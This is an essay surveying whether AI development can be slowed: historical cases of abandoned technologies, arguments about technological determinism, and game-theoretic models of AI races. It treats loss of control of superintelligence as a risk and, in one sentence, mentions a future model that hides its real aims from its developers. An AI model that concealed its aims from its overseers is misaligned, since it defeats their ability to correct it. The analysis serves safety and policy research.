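Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many still need proper investigation. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for radiological "death dust". Treaties ended the weather modification programmes of the Vietnam War era. For centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England, because people wrongly believed that Parliament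 had banned them.

Maas thinks we underestimate how often governments abandon a technology or choose not to build it. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop far better than the ones nobody built. They also tend to assume that anything a government abandoned could never have worked.

In many of these cases, however, nobody gave up much. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built, but it is hard to see what a country would have gained by owning one. Some of the explanations are also doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time seem enough to explain it. The cases that matter most for AI are those in which someone gave up a large advantage.

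Human cloning seems to offer companies and armies little near-term advantage, because a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other. Barnett and colleagues accept cloning as a genuine counterexample, but point out that it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. The case shows that scientists and governments can leave a feasible technology alone when it offends people and offers little advantage.

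**Nuclear power** offered more, yet the United States nearly stopped building reactors. It could do so without much loss because it could burn coal and gas instead. Barnett and colleagues are right that we can learn little from this about a technology with no substitute. But France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors while many other rich countries got none from them, and neither choice left countries unable to compete. Countries can keep making different choices for a very long time when the alternatives are nearly as good.

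**Biological weapons** come closer to a real test, because they can kill on an enormous scale. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons altogether. But the United States gave up little compared with what it kept, because it already had nuclear weapons, and biological weapons were slow, unpredictable and could infect the side that used them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, which had no inspection system, and secretly expanded its own programme. The United States did not lose the Cold War as a result of stopping while its main rival carried on.

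Both sides of the debate over whether the course of AI is fixed cite nuclear weapons as evidence. Barnett and colleagues cite them as proof that nobody can stop a technology with a unique military advantage. According to Verfassungsblog, between 31 and 38 states started or considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most of them abandoned it. The two points are compatible, since nuclear weapons were developed but only nine states have them today. Some of the states that stopped had a substitute for their own weapons. South Korea and Taiwan, for instance, gave up their programmes under American pressure while relying on American protection.

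None of these is a clear case of a great power giving up a large, quick and irreplaceable advantage while its rival kept it, so they don't refute the narrow version of the Mechanize thesis. But the nuclear cases show that governments can change how large an advantage is. South Korea had less need for the bomb because an ally guaranteed its security, and it risked losing that ally if it pursued one.

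Restraint would probably be harder with AI than it was in most of these cases. Maas notes that restraint has often succeeded where a project was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, or where a single institution controlled the work. Several companies are developing AI, and they can sell each model they make while working on a better one.

### Whether, when, in what form and under whose control

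People who say that the course of AI is fixed may mean any of four things:

- AI that can do nearly all human work will arrive eventually.
- It will arrive at about a certain time.
- It will take a certain form, such as autonomous agents that replace workers.
- Certain people or organisations will control it.

The evidence for determinism is strongest for the eventual arrival of such AI. If it is possible and very useful, and many groups can work on it, one of them will probably build it given enough time. A lasting agreement among all of them could prevent this, but nobody has ever maintained one against incentives this strong. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that complete determinism ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. His objection is a good reason to call the arrival of such AI "very likely" rather than "certain", but it does not make permanent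 restraint likely.

Timing is much less settled. Dafoe argues that each breakthrough has a natural window. The main ideas behind neural networks, the kind of program in use today, existed long before computing was cheap enough for them to work well. Once computing is so cheap that any doctoral student can experiment, somebody will soon find what works. Barnett and colleagues calculate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, became available only around 2020.

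AI's history can also be read as evidence that its course was not fixed. Maas suggests that neural networks may have come decades late because early funding and hardware favoured another approach. Drago thinks AI then came early because of decisions such as Google's publication of the design that modern language models depend on and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which most of its staff did not expect to succeed.

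Nobody can rerun the past to test whether the course of AI was fixed. But investors partly determine the supply of computing power by deciding how many data centres to build. The window in which an AI advance could arrive might easily be five or ten years wide. Though short in the history of technology, that period matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to pause AI development.

Competition fixes the form of a technology only as far as that form affects who wins. People in Mesopotamia, Egypt and China all developed writing, but they wrote on clay, papyrus and bamboo respectively. Companies can probably keep a safety measure that makes an AI model 2% more expensive to run, but most will drop one that doubles the cost unless their rivals must bear the same cost.

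The argument about cleaning robots is therefore plausible wherever the human worker is the bottleneck, and less so where the law requires, or customers insist, that a person take responsibility. Drago expects a large market for tools that keep people employable. This probably would not be enough, because employers usually decide whether to automate a job, and they will compare the cost of the worker with the tool to the cost of the machine alone.

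Governments can also change which form of a technology is cheapest. Drago's best example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for decades until it could compete with coal, after which competition helped to spread it. Dafoe warns that such steering is difficult, because someone has to find two workable paths and then foresee where each leads. Anyone who could reliably find such paths could make a fortune from it, even without foreseeing where they lead.

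Determinism is least useful for predicting who will control a technology. Cases of simultaneous invention suggest that the telephone was inevitable, but its ownership seems to have depended partly on chance. The order in which the lawyers filed their papers on the same day helped to decide that Bell, not Gray, got the patent. Germany and Britain were both on course to have jet engines, and it mattered a good deal to each which country would have them in large numbers first. Even if advanced AI is sure to come, it could belong to one company, to a few governments that inspect each other, or to anyone who downloads it. The record of simultaneous invention gives no reason to expect one of these outcomes over the others.

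### What a few years could be worth

Barnett and colleagues treat a delay as a minor qualification because they think the outcome will be the same anyway. But their case for hurrying is that people would get cures and wealth sooner, which is a benefit only if a few years matter. In that case, a delay of a few years can also matter for safety.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI able to do nearly all human work will certainly arrive, in 2035 without a delay and in 2037 with one. The chance of having a reliable way to control it is 40% by 2035 and rises by ten percentage points a year, reaching 60% by 2037. The chance of a disaster is 5% with such a method and 30% without it. The overall chance of disaster is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20% if AI arrives in 2035, and 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15% if it arrives in 2037. The delay reduces the risk by a quarter even though the same AI is still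 built. Bostrom's calculation is meant for questions such as whether that reduction is worth two more years without the cures.

Extra time helps only if people make good use of it. If safety researchers can make no progress until they have the next generation of models to study, waiting longer for those models gains nothing. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which engineers could have invented before the car but drivers did not get until decades after it. Some safety work would happen without any special effort, because customers want it. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, but Dafoe guesses that without them the market might have produced something equivalent about two years later. He would put extra effort into problems that today's products give companies little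 reason to solve, such as a future model that hides its real aims from its developers.

A company with a lead of a few months could not delay AI development by two years by waiting alone. Its rivals would also have to wait, including any that could gain by going ahead.

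## Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

If each company or country would gain by going ahead with AI while its rivals waited, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Executives, journalists and government advisers often describe it that way. But if each would rather wait if the others did too, the race is a stag hunt, and an agreement to slow down would be much easier to keep.

### The two games

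*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the prisoner's dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray.

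The version of the testing game in which beating the other company to market pays well is a prisoner's dilemma. This table gives both companies' results, A's first and B's second:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each company gains 1 by breaking an agreement to wait, so the agreement needs a penalty. A fine just over 1 is enough if inspectors catch every breach, but it must exceed 2 if they catch only half.

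In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. The testing game has this structure when beating the rival brings little:

| Stag hunt | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here neither company gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping, so enough inspection for each to trust the other will sustain the agreement without fines.

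In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but a company that slowed down alone risked defeat. Both conditions also hold in a stag hunt. The two games differ only in whether a company would still race if it knew its rival would slow down, which the description leaves out.

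### A worked example

Carlsmith argues that a catastrophe could be bad enough to turn a race to superintelligence into a stag hunt, and gives some round numbers for a race between two countries. If your country alone rushes, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the rival alone rushes, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and otherwise the outcome is somewhere in value between your country leading and the rival leading.

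Which game this is depends on how much each outcome is worth. The numbers here are only illustrative, and nobody has measured any of these quantities. Let extinction be worth 0, a world led by your country 1, and a world led by the rival *v*, which lies between 0 and 1. A shared world is worth the average of the last two. The rival values the outcomes the same way, with the roles reversed. Carlsmith gives no figures for what happens if both rush, so assume that each is equally likely to finish first and that the risk depends only on which one does.

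| What the countries do | Your expected result | If *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 = 0.45 + 0.45*v* | 0.675 |
| Only you rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0.4 × *v* = 0.4*v* | 0.2 |
| Both rush | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4*v* = 0.25 + 0.2*v* | 0.35 |

If the rival is going to rush, you get 0.25 + 0.2*v* by rushing and 0.4*v* by waiting, so rushing is better whenever *v* is below 1.25. Since *v* is never more than 1, rushing is always better. The same is true for the rival if it expects you to rush, so both rushing is always an equilibrium.

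If the rival is going to wait, you get 0.45 + 0.45*v* by waiting and 0.5 by rushing, so waiting is at least as good when *v* is 1/9 or more. Above 1/9, the game is a stag hunt, because there is a second equilibrium in which both countries wait. A country that thought a world led by its rival would be only an eighth as good as one it led itself would still have no reason to break an agreement that the rival was keeping. Below 1/9, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing is dominant even though both countries would prefer to wait together.

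To choose waiting, you would need some confidence that the rival will wait too. If *v* is 0.5 and you think the rival will wait with probability *q*, you expect 0.675*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) from waiting and 0.5*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*) from rushing. Waiting is better when 0.175*q* is greater than 0.15(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 46%. You need more confidence the more you dislike a world led by the rival, which a lower *v* represents. The threshold is 84% when *v* is 0.2 and 22.5% when *v* is 0.8.

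The example is a prisoner's dilemma only because each country believes that its own AI would be safer than the rival's, and they can't both be right. If both put the risk at 55% whoever rushed, a country that rushed alone would get 0.45, which is less than 0.45 + 0.45*v* for any *v* above 0, so the dilemma would disappear.

Waiting must also reduce the risk enough. With *v* at 0.5, it is an equilibrium for both countries to wait only if doing so brings the risk down to a third or less. If safety researchers would make little progress in the extra time, a country does better by rushing, even if it is sure that its rival will wait.

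The example may also be too pessimistic, because a second project could add to the danger. Carlsmith points out that both countries waiting might then be the only equilibrium. Suppose that when both rush, the two AIs fail independently and humanity survives only if neither goes wrong. The chance of survival falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. With *v* at 0.5, you get 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 by joining the race and 0.2 by staying out, so waiting is better even if the rival is certain to rush.

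### The case for a stag hunt

Abraham and colleagues find that the race could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In their model, the first country to develop AGI (AI that can do most or all of the mental work that matters to an economy or an army) receives *F*, and the other receives *S*. If either country accelerates by neglecting safety, both lose *c*. Each has an even chance of finishing first when both go at the same speed, but if one accelerates alone, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) and loses *c*. If *F* is 10, *S* is 4 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 1.8. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1, because the gain exceeds the loss, and a stag hunt if *c* is 3, because it doesn't.

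A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. It finds that adding existential risks to this game could create the conditions for cooperation.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revise them in three steps. Only the order of the numbers in each row matters.

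| | Neither races | You race alone | Both race | The rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers of an AI race include loss of control, misuse and nuclear war. Better technical methods would not remove all of them, because laws and institutions also need time to adapt. Counting these dangers in the payoffs makes a race worse for everyone, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

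Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next question whether AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, as supporters of racing expect. They argue that dominance might require AI many generations ahead of the rival's, and that the rival could prevent such a lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the project. Racing alone would then be no better than waiting together. Finally, they add what the countries could gain from working together on safety, which makes the game a stag hunt.

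The last step is the weakest, because two countries can both decline to race without cooperating. The argument works without it, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the dangers of hurried development only when both countries race, but a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If that risk lowered the value of racing alone from 3 to 2, the game would already be a stag hunt.

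They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They consider that situation unrealistic, partly because holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a simple formula for how high the risk of losing control of superintelligence must be before waiting is better than building it, provided the rival also waits. If nobody builds it, nothing changes and everyone gets 0. If someone builds it, there is a probability *p* that they lose control and everyone loses *D*; otherwise, the builder gains *W*. Someone who builds it while the rival waits can therefore expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is less than 0 when *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

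The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody can lose to a rival who is waiting. (Losing matters in Carlsmith's example because waiting there leads to a world that the rival partly leads.) But the worse losing would be, the more you need to trust the rival to wait before you wait yourself. Suppose the risk is 20% and losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. When losing the race is as bad as winning is good, waiting is better if you think there is at least a 44% chance that the rival will wait too. If losing is three times as bad, the figure rises to 62%.

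In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one country to be ahead of the other. They assume that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and a winner who paused has none. Their formulas can be applied to two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Both countries will then race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, in which each country does best to match the other's choice. Above 8.9 times, each country would pause whatever the other did.

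If one country is well ahead, it may pause while the follower races to try to overtake it. For a leader with an 88% chance of winning when both go at the same speed, this happens if losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. A promise by the leader to pause would not stop the follower, because the follower races even when it is sure the leader has paused.

### Building it and using it

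*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, and each refrains from attacking because the other could strike back. But if advanced AI is as dangerous as safety advocates believe, building it is the same act as "firing" it. If one country kept a promise not to build superintelligence while its rival built it in secret and managed to control it, the first country would already have lost and would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence can't work unless people put the chance of catastrophe well above 50%.

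Ash is right that nobody could retaliate in kind, but a country in a stag hunt holds back because it fears its own AI, and it would do so even if it had no enemies. The essay compares this to a worry during the making of the first atomic bomb that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that the chance was small, but if it had been high enough, no country would have wanted to set off a bomb, whatever its enemies did. Ash's 50% threshold is right only for someone who thinks losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good.

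The argument is stronger as a warning about misplaced trust. A country deceived about superintelligence may have no second chance, whereas one deceived about its rival's nuclear weapons can still have weapons of its own.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a different difficulty in 2024. He argued that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that a country a few months behind could be behind forever. In the essay's formula, *W* and *D* then rise together, and if they rise in proportion, the threshold does not change. So persuading governments that superintelligence is possible might not bring an agreement any closer unless they also believe that it is hard to control.

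Another kind of deterrence could work before the AI is finished. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states threaten to sabotage any rival project that gets close to superintelligence, first through covert action and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this strategy might gain time. But they warn that it could escalate into nuclear war, and that better algorithms will eventually make large data centres, the obvious targets, unnecessary.

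### Actors who want no agreement

In both games, each side would rather that everyone waited than that everyone rushed. Carlsmith notes that an actor who doesn't believe in the risk may not share this preference. Suppose a country thinks the chance of extinction is 1% whatever anyone does, sets *v* at 0.5, and thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a race. Its expected payoff is 0.99 if it rushes alone, 0.79 if both sides rush, 0.74 if both wait, and 0.50 if it waits alone, so it would rather that both rushed than that both waited.

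This country will rush whatever its rival does, so from outside it looks like a player in a prisoner's dilemma. But it prefers the race, so it would refuse even an agreement with perfect inspections and heavy fines. (Game theorists call the game Deadlock when both sides have this preference.) Its rival might accept Carlsmith's figures and badly want to wait, but because the first country will rush, the rival would get 0.35 by rushing and only 0.2 by waiting. One country that rejects the figures can therefore be enough to make both race.

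An actor can also believe in the risk and still prefer the race, if it thinks living under the rival would be worse than extinction. In the worked example, this requires a *v* below −0.8. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might reason this way, as some people did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red". Evidence that AI is dangerous could change a disbeliever's mind, but it would do little to persuade someone who reasons this way. That person would need to hear how the rival would treat the loser.

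### Telling the games apart

Companies and governments are plainly in a hurry, but this tells us little about which game they are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can be racing even though going fast is not clearly good for them, even selfishly. Other behaviour is more informative:

| | Player in a prisoner's dilemma | Player in a stag hunt | Disbeliever |
|---|---|---|---|
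| Is sure that the rival will wait | rushes | waits | rushes |
| Can sign an agreement with inspections but no penalties | signs, then cheats | signs and complies | refuses |
| Can sign an agreement with inspections and large penalties | signs and complies | signs and complies | refuses |

The best evidence would be how a company acts when it has good reason to think its rivals are holding back. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 gave its competitors such a reason, but a short pause leaves them little time to change their plans.

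Statements are weaker evidence. According to Axios, Altman said that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest", and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing it down. If Altman and the signatories are sincere, they are not disbelievers. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would want the same framework, so we can't tell from the petition which of the two games the companies are in.

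*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk at 10% or more, while Altman has called it "not zero". The essay concludes that, given these leaders' own views, cooperation with China should be possible. That doesn't follow from the estimates alone, because it also depends on how good the leaders think winning would be and how much they think waiting would reduce the risk. One commenter on the essay observes that for an individual, getting superintelligence soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. An executive who thinks so might value winning nearly as much as he fears losing control, which would put his threshold close to 50%.

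The evidence about governments is mixed. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. But President Trump rescinded that order soon after taking office, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Trump has since said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, which is odd if the two countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. But a secret programme would leave few public signs, so this evidence is only partly reassuring.

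The American and Chinese governments may not be playing the same game. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards in the same way, and think that cooperation requires each to know that the other shares its assessment. If American officials kept convincing evidence of danger secret, they might want to wait, but they would still have to assume that China, which had not seen the evidence, would rush.

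## When racing is stable and when restraint is

In the payoff tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, each side chooses once between waiting and rushing. Real AI developers choose how fast to go, can change speed from month to month, and see some of what their rivals do. In models that include some of these features, racing or restraint is stable when it is an equilibrium, and both can be stable at once, as in the stag hunt.

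### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the first formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's working AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's working AI as bad as a disaster.

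Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, all the teams choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams take full precautions.

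The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more knowledge both make the race more dangerous here. When capabilities are public, the leading team needs to take only enough risk to stay ahead of the second. It can take precautions if it has a big lead, but not if the second team is close behind.

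Adding teams sometimes makes disaster less likely. If *μ* is 10, so that skill counts for much more than skimping on safety, and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

The result about knowledge also depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* studies races in which a small lead only makes victory more likely. It finds that revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but harder if they learn they are close. Luck and judgement play a large part in AI research, so *Racing to the Precipice* probably overstates the danger of letting rivals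 know where they stand.

### How the number of firms matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms must divide limited resources between speed, which makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm's arrival. When more firms share a fixed industry total, each spends a larger fraction of its resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

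The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. They race because a firm that drops out can still be destroyed in a catastrophe that another firm causes. Suppose, for illustration, that winning without a catastrophe is worth 40, a catastrophe is worth −60 to everyone, and the chance of catastrophe is 50% whoever wins. The winner's expected value is 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, and everyone else's is −30. A firm that joins four equal rivals has a one in five chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−30) = −26, which is better than the −30 it gets by staying out. All five would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give each of them 0.

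This could explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on the race. Bueno de Mesquita suggests as much in the university's account of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026), because a rule that binds every firm relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up. In this model, a firm can also benefit by credibly committing to go slowly, because its competitors slow down too in response.

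Capping chips could make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few leading developers. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. The model does not settle whether one company should have so much power, so the case for fewer firms is weaker outside it.

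Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for a race between three labs, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

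In Gan's model, labs race for two reasons besides ordinary impatience. Each wants the commercial lead, and each considers only its own share of the danger it creates, which is a third when there are three labs. Removing the contest for the lead first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. But Gan does not measure how strongly labs care about the lead. He assumes that they put half their computing power into making models more capable, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that split. If real labs race mainly because they underestimate the danger, Gan would still attribute their haste to the contest under this method.

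As in the Chicago model, adding labs makes each one race harder, at least if the industry's total danger at a given research effort stays the same. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, with no limit on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

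### Two firms that choose their speed

In these models, developers mostly choose one level of effort and keep it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms change speed at any time, between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. A firm that always races will eventually exceed the threshold, but one that advances at speed *g* can keep pace with it.

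The risk of disaster depends on the frontier, which is the capability of the more capable firm. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet) stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. If development pauses above the threshold, the danger remains until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

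Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate exp(*αA* − *βB*), where *α* measures how strongly its own progress raises its profits and *β* how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader plays its best response, which may mean racing for a while and then waiting. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold and advance at speed *g* if they are on it. If they are a little above it, they pause, but if they are too far above it, they give up on safety and race.

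Take two firms that start level on the threshold, and suppose that the hazard above it is a constant *λ*. If both race, their profits grow at rate *α* − *β* and they run the risk *λ*. If both pace, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*) but they run no risk. As a multiple of current annual profits, each firm's expected total is:

- 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)) if both race;
- 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both pace.

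Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, or *r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) ≤ *r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*). This simplifies to *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.2, the hazard *λ* must be at least 0.1 a year, which is about a 9.5% chance of disaster in the first year.

This condition compares two outcomes, and neither firm can choose an outcome by itself. It does not tell us at what hazard racing stops being an equilibrium. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, that happens only above (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.3, this higher cutoff is 0.25 a year. With *r* at 0.3, the model gives three kinds of result:

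| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | racing only |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | pacing only |

**Below 0.1**, lasting restraint is impossible. A firm that races alone sets the frontier, so it faces the same risk as if both firms raced, and it earns at least as much because its rival is no further ahead. Racing therefore guarantees it at least the value of joint racing, which is higher than the value of joint pacing.

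**Between 0.1 and 0.25**, both firms would be better off pacing, but they can get stuck in a race. A firm level with a rival that always races can't improve safety by slowing down, because the rival still pushes the frontier forward. A firm with a lead can gain some safety by slowing down, but only until the rival catches up. Each year it paces on the threshold instead of racing, it gives up 0.5 units of capability, which costs it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in profit growth, more than the risk it avoids. If both firms slowed down, each would get 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of this back, because its rival would advance more slowly too. The middle range is therefore widest when rivals do each other the most commercial damage.

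Above 0.25, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never slowed down.

If the hazard rises as the frontier advances, the same cutoffs apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

Some industry statements fit the middle range. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Neither man gave anything up by saying this, so it is weak evidence.

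Even firms that could sustain pacing may start too late. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, two firms that are level but above the threshold will pause together only if safety will catch up within about a year. If it would take longer, they do better by racing, because they would lose too much growth and face too much danger while waiting. At a hazard of 0.25, they would wait about two years.

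Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.1, and a hazard of 0.15 would rule out the race. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing is still an equilibrium if the hazard is small enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Firms can also sustain pacing without a regulator if each threatens to race forever once either firm races. For hazards up to the higher cutoff, this threat works whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. But the firms' best arrangement may not be safe. With the figures above and a hazard of 0.15, both firms do better in an equilibrium where they take turns at risky development than by pacing.

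### Whether greater danger slows a race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* finds that more danger favours pacing, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a larger catastrophe does not deter a race. In the second paper, the harm from catastrophe lowers every player's payoff whether it goes first or not, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to race. The disagreement depends on whether one player's restraint can make disaster less likely. It can if a rival is likely to respond by slowing down too, but not if the rival will build the same dangerous AI anyway.

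Firms' incentives also depend on whether the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, mostly assume that it does, but they also consider a danger that remains after everyone has stopped. In that case, a firm has less to lose by continuing if the existing danger is high. Only the additional danger from going further gives it a reason to stop. Warnings that AI is already very dangerous could then encourage firms to continue, unless they also show that the next model would increase the danger.

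### What rivals can see

In the basic version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm sees at once if the other speeds up. In reality, a company can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside knows. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, between developing a model and deploying it, and assume the rival learns about the model only when it is deployed. A firm that races secretly can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out. The rival may then race too, but it can't undo the lead.

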